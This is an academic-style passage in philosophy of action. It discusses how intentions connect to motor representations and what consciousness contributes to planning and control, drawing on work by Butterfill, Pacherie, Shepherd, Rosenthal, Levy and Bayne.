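Motor representations specify goals as well as movements. A person closes her hand to grasp something with ordinary pliers, but opens it to grasp something with reverse pliers. Researchers have found activity in motor areas that accompanies the grasp with either tool.

Butterfill, in *Twin Interface Problems*, sets out the assumptions that together create the problem:

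1. Motor representations specify goals.
2. Intentions specify goals.
3. Some actions involve both.
4. People cannot reason from one to the other, perhaps because the formats differ.

Imagine you are strapped to a wheel that is about to plunge you into freezing water. There is a lever on your right and a button on your left. You decide that the lever offers the better chance and reach for it. It can't be luck that your intention and the motor representations guiding your hand had the same goal. The sight of the lever cannot have produced both by itself, because you saw the button too and had to choose. Something may translate intentions into motor representations, but Butterfill and Sinigaglia object that nobody knows how this would work or even how to investigate it.

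Shepherd's *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* (2017) illustrates the gap between the two levels with a study of typists who averaged 68 words a minute. They became much slower and less accurate when they had to type only the letters in a word that one hand normally types, because they did not know which hand typed which letters. Yet their fingers pressed the right keys when they intended to type the whole word.

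### Pointing to an action instead of describing it

Butterfill and Sinigaglia's own solution is that an intention can refer to an action without describing it. If you point to a route on a map and say "Follow this route", you pick out the route without describing it. Similarly, a surgeon might rehearse delicate grips in her imagination, find one that works, and think "Do that." She is thinking about a way of gripping, but a motor representation determines which one. Butterfill and Sinigaglia call this deferring to the motor representation.

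They argue that people can acquire such concepts only by experiencing actions, real or imagined, but can keep using them without new experiences. They also conjecture that intentions reliably produce movements only through such concepts. If so, a creature that had never experienced acting might be unable to form intentions that move its body. This would not mean that Nora has to feel anything when she reaches for her keys on Friday.

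Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that someone who points at a map must already know which line is the right one. Likewise, an intention can defer to the right motor representation only if something has already matched the two, and the solution was supposed to explain that matching. Butterfill and Sinigaglia could reply that the surgeon has just produced the relevant representation herself by imagining the grip, but this doesn't explain the case of Nora, who does not rehearse picking up her keys.

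### Links learned through practice

Mylopoulos and Pacherie's solution, first published in 2017, relies on learning. They distinguish two kinds of action concept. A figure skating fan who has never skated can recognise a triple salchow, and so has a concept of it. A skater who can do the jump has an "executable" concept, which she acquired by performing it. When an executable concept is part of a proximal intention, it activates a motor schema, a stored outline of that kind of movement with some values left open. For reaching, these might include the distance to the target, the speed of approach and the angles of the elbow and arm. Nora's attention to her keys helps supply the values, and the result is a complete motor intention.

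This solution depends on the two visual streams being less separate than Pacherie assumed in 2008, when she relied on Milner and Goodale's theory. The 2019 revision draws on research that divides the dorsal stream into two systems. A "grasp" system processes the shape and position of visible objects, while a "use" system stores skilled ways of handling familiar ones. Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that motor schemas may belong to the "use" system, which exchanges information with the ventral stream.

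McIntosh and Lashley found evidence that knowledge affects grasping. They took two popular British brands of matchbox, one 25 per cent larger than the other, and made a replica of each in the other's size. People opened their hands wider for the shrunken replica of the larger brand than for a normal box of the smaller brand, although the two were the same size.

Shepherd objects that the solution only moves the problem, because we still need to know how an action concept, which belongs to reasoning, is connected to a motor schema, which belongs to movement. Mylopoulos and Pacherie answer that people learn the connection as they learn the action. This kind of association does not require translation. For example, a dog can sit when its owner says "sit" without translating the word into instructions for its legs.

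It is harder to explain how the right details reach the schema, so that Nora reaches for her keys and not her phone. Mylopoulos and Pacherie say that attention does this, but Shepherd thinks their answer redescribes the process without explaining it. He has a point, though researchers can at least measure attention. The 2019 paper cites work on two brain systems that direct it. One prepares a person for the target she expects and for her response to it, and the other redirects her attention when something relevant to her goal appears elsewhere.

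### Intentions that contain motor content

Shepherd proposes instead that some intentions, though not all, have content in both formats. The sentence-like part lets a person reason with the intention, and the motor part lets it guide her movements directly. Nora's plan on Monday, for example, needed no motor content, and Shepherd accepts that a learned link may be enough for something as familiar as picking up one's own coffee mug.

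His evidence comes from experiments in which people try to hit a target on a screen with a cursor, which they control with a hand they cannot see. Suppose the experimenters make the cursor move 45 degrees clockwise of the hand's direction. If they explain this to people and provide a marker 45 degrees anticlockwise of the target, people aim at the marker and hit the target at once.

In a study by Mazzoni and Krakauer, however, people then began to miss the target. The motor system compares the cursor with the place the person aimed at, not with the target. Since the cursor keeps appearing 45 degrees clockwise of the marker, the motor system gradually shifts the hand further anticlockwise. After a shift of 10 degrees, for example, a person who aims at the marker will miss the target by 10 degrees, even though her strategy was correct. When Taylor and Ivry gave participants 320 attempts instead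 of 80, the participants learned to adjust their aim and almost eliminated the error. Day and colleagues later had people report their aim before each movement. The unconscious adjustment was largest in the direction each person aimed most often, and smaller in directions further from it.

Shepherd concludes that a conscious intention sets the point around which the motor system learns. He thinks the best explanation is that the intention specifies the direction of aim in a motor format. He also uses the experiments against Butterfill and Sinigaglia, arguing that people who adjust their aim override their motor representations rather than defer to them. This second argument is weaker, because someone who changes her aim could be deferring to the motor representation of a different reach.

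Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that the experiments show only close coordination between intentions and the motor system. Everyone in the debate already accepts that what a person aims at affects how her hand moves. The results fit Shepherd's view, but they would also fit a learned link between two states with different formats. Shepherd's proposal also raises the interface problem again, this time inside the intention, because something must ensure that the intention's two contents have the same goal.

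### Whether action poses a special problem

Shepherd accepts that some translation may be necessary, but denies that this difficulty is unique to action. People combine different formats whenever they describe a scene in words, read a map, or estimate which of two crowds is larger and then report the answer. He suggests that they learn to reinterpret simpler representations in terms of more general concepts, perhaps by the same process by which they acquire those concepts. On this view, the interface problem is "everyone's problem", and a general theory of concepts should solve it.

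The problem is also smaller if, as Burnston argues, an intention only makes some contents of a motor representation more likely, without determining them. Nora's intention to pick up a cup doesn't settle which grip to use, how hard to squeeze or the angle of approach, which depend partly on the cup's size and position. Mylopoulos and Pacherie accept Burnston's claim for their own model, and Wu suggests that intentions make some contents more likely by directing attention to the right object.

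These replies reduce the problem but do not remove it. Even an intention that only favours some movements must favour those directed at the lever over those directed at the button. Learning and attention together offer the most promising explanation, since we already have reason to believe in both processes, but nobody has fully described the link. The existing proposals also do not settle what went wrong when John sank to his knees. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* (2025) reviews four of them and argues that none solves the problem of intentions that cause movements in the wrong way.

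### Whether motor intentions are intentions

Pacherie acknowledges that motor intentions are unusual, because they lack the format of ordinary intentions and people may be unaware of them. She still calls them intentions because they represent goals and the means to them, succeed when the world comes to fit them, and cause what they represent. Motor representations can also occur without causing what they represent, as when someone watches another person act, and Mylopoulos and Pacherie reserve "motor intention" for those that produce movements.

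In *Motor Intentions*, Brozzo replies that intentions must meet stricter conditions. A person should have conscious access to what an intention represents and be able to combine the intention with her other attitudes. The intention should also be consistent with her other intentions and beliefs, or she is irrational. In the tilted-line experiment, people believed that their hands were moving straight ahead while their motor representations directed their hands to one side. If those representations were intentions, this conflict would make the people irrational, but nobody would call them that.

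Brozzo allows for some intentions about movement. The same people also had a motor representation of reaching for the target, and they could be aware that they were reaching for it. She thinks a genuine intention can correspond to a motor representation of this more general kind. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that such intentions are hard to distinguish from proximal ones.

They also argue that motor intentions meet the demand for consistency indirectly. Proximal intentions limit which motor intentions can form, and monitoring at all three levels normally catches conflicts that arise later. This explains why people's movements usually fit their plans, but it does not make motor intentions subject to the norms of planning. A car's power steering, which has no intentions, also keeps the wheels in line with the driver's plan.

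Researchers also disagree about how much of the motor level people can be aware of. Brozzo and Shepherd appeal to motor imagery, in which people imagine their own movements from the inside. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that people who do this may be aware only of imagined sensations, not of the motor representations that produce them. They allow that some of what the "use" system represents may last long enough to become conscious, but the details the "grasp" system computes probably do not.

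Bratman's theory can accommodate most of the model without counting motor intentions as intentions. He had long argued that whatever guides detailed movements need not be an intention. If motor intentions are not intentions in his sense, unconscious corrections to Nora's grip do not undermine the claim that intentions are plans. If we call them intentions, we must accept that some intentions are neither used in reasoning nor subject to its norms. Either way, the planning theory and the evidence for unconscious control concern different parts of the same action, though how those parts connect is still unsettled.

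The classification matters more for routine acts. Pacherie counts a movement as an action if a motor intention causes and guides it, but as an intentional action only if a proximal intention also causes and guides it. A smoker who lights a cigarette without noticing therefore acts, but not intentionally. The act becomes intentional when he notices and decides to go on. Schlosser could say that the smoker acts intentionally even without noticing, provided he once took up smoking deliberately and would still endorse the habit.

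## What consciousness adds to planning, 2002–2026

Rosenthal thinks that little would have gone differently if Nora had gone through the whole week with the same plan but had never been conscious of it. In his view, people who give consciousness a large role in planning tend to make the wrong comparison. Nora can do more awake than asleep, and more with a plan than without one, but neither difference shows what the plan gains by being conscious. For that, we would have to compare a conscious plan with an unconscious one that has the same content.

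Rosenthal expects the difference to be small. Applied to plans, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whether it is rational to go from one thought or intention to the next depends on their contents.
2. A state has its content whether or not it is conscious.
3. Thoughts and intentions tend to cause one another in ways that reflect their contents.
4. So an unconscious plan will tend to lead to the right next steps.
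5. So making the plan conscious adds little to how rationally the person plans.

For example, Nora intends to be across town by two and believes the drive takes half an hour. Together, these two states lead her to leave at half past one because of what they represent. Rosenthal doesn't deny that her awareness of them has effects, but he thinks the effects are too small and varied to be of regular benefit.

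An unconscious plan can lead to the right next step only if it interacts with the relevant beliefs and other plans. Rosenthal assumes that it usually will, but Neil Levy and Tim Bayne argue that this interaction requires consciousness.

People also revise their plans, and the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that a person needs beliefs about their own beliefs and desires to revise them rationally. Rosenthal disagrees. If Nora's plan to collect a parcel at quarter to three conflicts with her appointment, the two plans may compete until the one with stronger links to her other attitudes wins. Even if some process in her checks for conflicts, it only has to detect that one plan clashes with another, not that both are hers. The compatibility filter in the 1988 program did much the same.

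For experimental support, Rosenthal cites a 2006 study by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues of people choosing what to buy. Conscious deliberation improved simple choices but worsened complex ones. Other researchers have since had trouble repeating the result for complex choices. The study also concerns how people compare products, not whether anyone can keep and carry out a plan without being aware of it.

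Rosenthal accepts that people do sums more efficiently when they reason consciously, but he attributes this to the words they use. People learn the rules of arithmetic by saying the steps, and on his theory, putting a thought into words also makes it conscious. If Nora is more punctual on days when she tells herself "leave at half past one", he could say that the words help her and that her awareness merely comes with them.

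Part of the disagreement is about what "conscious" means. For Rosenthal, a plan is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about having it. Levy and Pacherie mean something close to availability, and Bayne means that there is something it is like to be in the state. Nora might gain little from thinking of the plan as her own but much from being able to use it in her reasoning. Rosenthal intends his argument to cover views like Levy's, but the unconscious plans he describes interact with many other attitudes, so they have much of what Levy calls consciousness.

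### Forming a plan consciously

The philosopher Marc Slors distinguishes intentions a person becomes aware of from those she forms consciously. Walking home, Nora may notice that she is going to stop for bread. She is aware of this intention but did not consciously form it. Before deciding which dentist to see, by contrast, she compared two, looked at her diary and checked which one took her insurance. That intention depended on information she had consciously gathered and considered together.

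Parts of forming such an intention can be unconscious. Consciousness may help a person start deliberating, compare her options, stop, and avoid reopening the question, while an unconscious preference determines which option she picks. If the two dentists are equally good and Nora picks one because his name is familiar, she has still formed her intention consciously in Slors's sense, since she could not have formed it without the conscious work.

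Libet's students had no reason to prefer one moment to another, so they could hardly have formed an intention of this kind about when to flex. They could only become aware of an intention or urge that had arisen in some other way.

Rosenthal could reply that Nora needed the information about the dentists but didn't need to be conscious of it. To answer him, we need to know how much information people can combine without awareness.

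### Checking a plan against everything else

In a 2014 book, Levy argued that a person deserves blame for a bad act only if she was conscious of the facts that made it bad. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, explains what Levy means by "conscious". For Levy, a person is conscious of information if she could retrieve it effortlessly, given a wide range of ordinary cues, and it is currently shaping what she thinks or does. His account doesn't concern experience. Nora's plan meets the first condition all week, since any mention of Friday afternoon would bring it to mind, but it meets the second only some of the time.

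Levy relies on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. As *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022) describes it, attention can strengthen a mental representation until it crosses a threshold and becomes available to many brain systems at once, including those for planning, deciding, speaking and forming long-term memories. Levy concludes that only conscious information can interact with the full range of a person's attitudes. Unconscious information reaches fewer systems, so behaviour that depends on it adapts poorly to new circumstances.

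Bratman holds that a person's plans must be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, which seems to require this kind of reach. Suppose Nora thinks of collecting her parcel at quarter to three on Friday. The obstacle might be her appointment, her belief that the depot closes at two, or a promise to drive her sister to the station. These have little in common, and she can't know in advance which will matter. If the idea reached only the processes that guide her driving, they might get her safely to the depot but would not detect any of these obstacles.

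Levy's evidence comes largely from people who act while asleep. In May 1987 Kenneth Parks got up from his couch, drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home, choked his father-in-law unconscious and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. He had a history of sleepwalking, two recordings of his sleep were abnormal, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld his acquittal. In another case, a patient who had taken a drug for insomnia got out of bed, logged on to her email and sent three messages in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day, but remembered none of this afterwards.

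Levy explains such behaviour by what he calls action scripts. A driver learning to change gear practises a series of movements until each one triggers the next, and once something starts the series, it runs to the end. Scripts may explain how Parks could drive, but they explain the emails less well, because the patient had to choose whom to invite, to what and for when. To support Levy's claim about integration, we would also need to know whether she could have noticed that she was already busy the next evening.

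Rosenthal's complaint about comparisons also applies to these cases. A sleepwalker differs from other people in far more than whether her plan is conscious, so she may behave rigidly because she is asleep. Better evidence would come from comparing people who are awake and differ only in whether they are conscious of a particular fact.

*Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, raises another objection. Many attitudes that are not currently conscious could become so, and presumably would if the person's other attitudes demanded it. On Tuesday, for example, Nora isn't thinking about the dentist when her colleague suggests lunch on Friday, but the suggestion reminds her of her appointment and she sees that she can't do both. It seems that a plan can remain subject to checks as long as it could become conscious.

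The example also creates a difficulty for Levy. Nora thinks of her dentist appointment without consciously going through all her plans to see which conflict with Friday lunch, so an unconscious process must have already found the relevant plan among hundreds of irrelevant ones. Rosenthal can cite this as the kind of integration that he says happens without consciousness. Levy can reply that once Nora has noticed a possible conflict, she still has to work out whether she could have an early lunch, whether her colleague would mind waiting until Monday, and how much either matters to her.

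Lumer takes a position between theirs. He thinks people can deliberate unconsciously and that what they then do is still action. But he reserves action in the full sense for cases where conscious deliberation takes account of all the person's values. On his view, a planner who was never conscious would still act for reasons, but those reasons might not include everything she cares about.

Carruthers and Matt King have argued that people are never conscious of their attitudes, which would seem to leave Levy's theory with no conscious attitudes to explain. Levy replies in *A role for consciousness after all* that their evidence need not worry philosophers. His 2014 thesis can also be defended on the ground that it requires people to be conscious of facts, not attitudes. The information that Nora's appointment is at two could be available throughout her mind even if her intention to keep it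 were not conscious in Carruthers's sense.

### Bayne's argument about volition

Bayne makes a stronger claim than Levy about a narrower class of states. He accepts that standing intentions need not be conscious, and mentions an argument that they can't be. His subject is volitions, which correspond roughly to proximal intentions, so his claim concerns Nora's getting up on Friday more than her plan on Wednesday. He argues as follows:

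1. Volition belongs to the person, not to a process inside her.
2. Whatever belongs to the person in this sense must be able to contribute to "central coordinating agency".
3. Only conscious representations can contribute to it.
4. So there are no unconscious volitions.

Bayne thinks line 1 is self-evident. He bases line 2 on a proposal by the philosopher Ian Phillips. The usual alternative, defining what belongs to the person by whether it is conscious, would assume what the argument is meant to prove. For line 3, he starts from perception. Information that people perceive unconsciously can speed up or slow down their thinking, but they need conscious access to it to use it in judging and planning. He thinks the same is true of volition.

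The idea that volition requires coordination comes from his discussion of anarchic hand syndrome. After damage to the middle of the frontal lobes or to the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain, some people find that one hand acts against their wishes. One patient said that the hand "has a mind of its own". It may grasp a doorknob, raise a cup of tea that they know is too hot, or seize the steering wheel while they are driving. They may hold it down with the other hand.

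The hand's movements have goals, so something in the patient must represent those goals and guide the hand. Bayne thinks these representations are probably unconscious, because patients seem to learn what the hand is doing the way they would learn what another person is doing. But he denies that the representations are volitions. Objects such as cups and doorknobs set off the movements regardless of what the patient believes or intends.

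Bayne contrasts the anarchic hand with someone who has resolved to avoid sugar but reaches for a doughnut at an office party. She would keep her hands in her pockets if she heard that the doughnut was poisonous, or that she would get a million dollars for resisting. As far as he knows, nothing of this kind would stop an anarchic hand. The person at the party acts against her resolution, but what she does still depends on her other attitudes.

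Anarchic hand syndrome supports line 2 better than line 3. It shows that a representation can guide a movement without being the person's volition. But the patient's goal representations are both unconscious and cut off from her other attitudes, so we can't infer from the syndrome whether an unconscious representation that was well connected to those attitudes would count as a volition.

Bayne's concession about standing intentions makes line 2 harder to defend. Nora's intention to see the dentist is hers even while she is asleep, but if it need not be conscious, lines 2 and 3 seem to imply that it isn't hers. Bayne could reply that a standing intention contributes indirectly, by giving rise to conscious thoughts and volitions. But Rosenthal thinks an unconscious volition becomes conscious a fraction of a second later, so it can also give rise to a conscious state. To exclude that volition,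 Bayne would have to explain why an occurrent state must contribute directly when a standing state need not.

Experiments using the psychologist Larry Jacoby's exclusion task offer some support for line 3. People see a word such as "reason", then the letters "rea", which they must complete to make any other word. They mostly succeed if they saw the first word clearly. If it appeared too briefly for them to see, they tend to complete the letters to make that same word. The unseen word affects what they do, but they can't use it to follow the instruction.

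Rosenthal replies that these people think they saw no word, so they do not think that writing "reason" breaks the rule. He concludes that the experiment is evidence about conscious perception, not about volition. His reply is fair for line 4, but line 3 covers every kind of representation. These people had taken in information relevant to their intention, yet it did not help them carry out that intention.

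In Bayer's experiment on if-then plans, however, an unseen triangle seemed to speed up the planned key press, though the statistics were borderline. Participants had already linked the triangle to one key, whereas people in the exclusion task had to use the unseen word to rule out a response and find another. If Bayer's result is sound, unconscious information may be able to trigger a response that a person has already planned, but be much less useful when the person has to work out what to do.

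Bayne also has to account for what people do while thinking about something else. Someone lost in thought may pace around a room, doodle, or tap her fingers on a desk. He says that she has a background awareness of pacing, which escapes her attention. He doesn't compare these acts to the movements of an anarchic hand, because she would stop pacing if she noticed a venomous snake in the corner.

Bayne argues that skilled people still know what they are doing, though they may seem to act without any such awareness, and that practice enlarges the units of action they are aware of. A beginner has to think about moving each leg, while an expert is aware of a longer sequence as one action. On his view, the representations of the expert's leg movements used to be volitions but have become subpersonal, so they are not unconscious volitions. Her remaining volitions each cover a longer sequence.

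Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they make the theory hard to test. If someone reports no awareness of a movement, Bayne can say either that she was aware of it in the background or that no volition guided it. He needs a way to choose between these replies that doesn't rely on the theory's predictions. Her memory isn't enough, since a long-distance driver may recall nothing of the last few miles and still have been aware of the road.

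Rosenthal's theory of consciousness also conflicts with the argument, because it implies that any volition could occur without the further thought that makes it conscious. Bayne answers that we may be "conscious of" a conscious state only in the sense in which we smile our smiles, with no second state directed at the first. He adds that the most scientific versions of Rosenthal's approach describe relations between subpersonal states, and so do not imply that a person can have an unconscious volition.

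### When a plan fails to come to mind

Failures of ordinary planning provide a different test. Bayne describes Pete, who normally takes his son Oscar to kindergarten before driving to work. One hot summer day the kindergarten is closed, and Pete has to look after Oscar at the office. He arrives preoccupied with work and leaves the boy asleep in the back of the car. By the time Pete realises what he has done, Oscar has died from the heat.

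Philosophers call such failures slips, and Santiago Amaya and Myrto Mylopoulos have written about them. Pete had not changed his mind, and he was aware of parking and of walking to his office. According to Bayne, Pete's intention to look after Oscar and his knowledge that Oscar was in the car failed to produce the right thoughts at the right time. Bratman's absent-minded cyclist makes a harmless slip of the same kind when he rides past the bookshop.

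Pete's plan was available in the everyday sense. If a colleague in the car park had asked who was looking after Oscar, he would have remembered at once. A plan can therefore be available for reasoning and report and still have no effect when it is needed. The plan did not meet Levy's second condition, that the information be shaping what the person thinks or does.

It may seem to follow that a plan works only if the person is conscious of it at the moment of action. A comparison with other cases suggests otherwise:

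| | Could state the plan if asked | Has it in mind at the time | Does the plan control the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who means to leave the hot tea alone, while her anarchic hand lifts it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pete, walking to his office | Yes | No | No |
| Nora, if the clock gets her up before she thinks of the dentist | Yes | No | Yes |

The patient has her plan in mind, but it can't control her hand. Nora's plan may get her up before she thinks of it, if the research on if-then plans is right. Pete's plan had to become active when he parked. A conscious thought of Oscar could have activated it, and so could an automatic response to a cue. If he had planned "when I switch off the engine, I will open the back door", he might have opened it while still thinking about work.

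Rosenthal can also explain why people who forget a plan usually fail to act on it. He suggests that whatever makes people behave in a certain way may also make the relevant states conscious. When a plan becomes active, it may separately cause the person to become aware of it and to act on it. If the plan stays inactive, as Pete's did, neither will happen, even if the awareness would have played no part in causing the action. Bayne claims only that slips are no objection to line 3 and, if anything, support it.

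An automatic response to a cue helps in fewer situations than a conscious thought does. The planned response would have worked if Pete had parked as usual, but not if a colleague had offered to park the car for him. Remembering Oscar would have helped in either case, because Pete could then have worked out what to do. The example fits Levy's view that consciousness makes behaviour flexible. However, it concerns what people can do with a plan they remember, and leaves open whether remembering it must involve any experience.

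### Control during the act, and acting together

Pacherie argued in 2014 that philosophers should not judge conscious agency mainly by whether conscious intentions start actions. That test, which Libet's work made famous, leaves out planning before an action and control during it. In *Conscious Intentions* (2015), Pacherie adds that control is one of the functions of intentions. This helps answer Velleman's objection that Bratman's theory gives spontaneous intentions no function. An intention to take an offered biscuit may involve no planning, but it can still guide the hand.

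Pacherie's evidence includes the version of the stopping experiment in which the targets swapped colours. The swap produced no automatic corrections. People told to follow the green target could still do so, but their movements took significantly longer. She infers that this correction required intentional control. Conscious control can also matter when the person doesn't intervene. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Pacherie holds that someone controls an action intentionally if she would have stepped in had automatic corrections failed. Nora, driving along a clear road and thinking about her tooth, is still in control if she would brake for a child running out.

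A sceptic could say that such emergencies are rare, so conscious control adds little to most actions. Pacherie's answer is that people need it much more when they act together. Her argument has these steps:

1. To act together, people need matching ideas of what they are trying to do, who will do what, and when.
2. They can agree on some of this beforehand, but they can't foresee everything that will come up.
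3. Automatic processes help while they act, but only within limits.
4. When these are not enough, people have to tell or show one another what they intend.
5. A person can deliberately communicate an intention only if she is aware of it.
6. So conscious intentions make flexible joint action possible.

The automatic processes in line 3 can work well. People tend to fall into the same rhythm, and two people searching a display together can divide it between them by seeing where the other is looking. But nobody can keep track of many partners at once, and sometimes people have to resist the tendency to synchronize. For example, Steve Reich's *Drumming* requires musicians to play the same rhythm out of step.

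To illustrate line 4, Pacherie cites a study by the psychologist Herbert Clark, who gave pairs of people the parts of a television stand and recorded them assembling it. They had made no plan in advance. One of them would suggest where a part went, and the other would agree, object or propose something else. Sometimes they used gestures instead, as when one person held out a screwdriver and the other took it. The talk kept the two people's plans aligned, though it had no direct effect on the stand.

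Nora and her dentist rely on this too. Before he starts drilling, they agree that she will raise her left hand if it hurts. When she raises it, he has to know that she means him to stop and isn't just stretching. She has to be aware of what she wants him to understand, at least in the sense that she can use that knowledge to choose the signal.

Line 5 therefore requires availability. *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions*, Pacherie's reply to a commentary on the paper, confirms that this is the kind of consciousness she means. Her argument does not show that Nora must feel her intentions or know them in the direct way that Carruthers thinks impossible.

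Dreßing's commentary, *Conscious Intentions* (2015), raises a more general difficulty. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, events in Nora's brain seem enough to explain why her hand goes up, which leaves nothing for her conscious intention to cause. Pacherie replies that Bratman and Anscombe face the same problem, as does anyone who thinks that mental states affect behaviour but can't be reduced to physical ones. She has no complete solution, but favours an approach based on Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Nora's intention might be the structuring cause, which explains why pain leads her to raise her hand, while events in her brain trigger the movement at that moment.

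Pacherie presents her claims about what conscious intentions do as empirical and testable, but she treats her account of their origin as speculation. She suggests that people became able to control their actions consciously because it helped them cooperate, and that they came to use this ability when acting alone only as a by-product. She calls this account a "creation myth" and does not claim that it is true. Her book *Agency* (2026) first considers much simpler forms of behaviour, then returns to the causal role of conscious states and to coordination between people.

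In Rosenthal's rival account, conscious thoughts and desires originated as a by-product. He suggests that early humans began to explain what others said and did by supposing that they had thoughts and desires. They then explained themselves in the same way, and with practice did so too quickly to notice the inference. Their own thoughts and desires then seemed immediately known to them, and so had become conscious. Rosenthal agrees that understanding one another was very useful, but thinks people gained nothing more when the inference became too quick to notice. People are usually conscious of the plans they talk about, but this does not favour either account, since both connect conscious intentions with social life.
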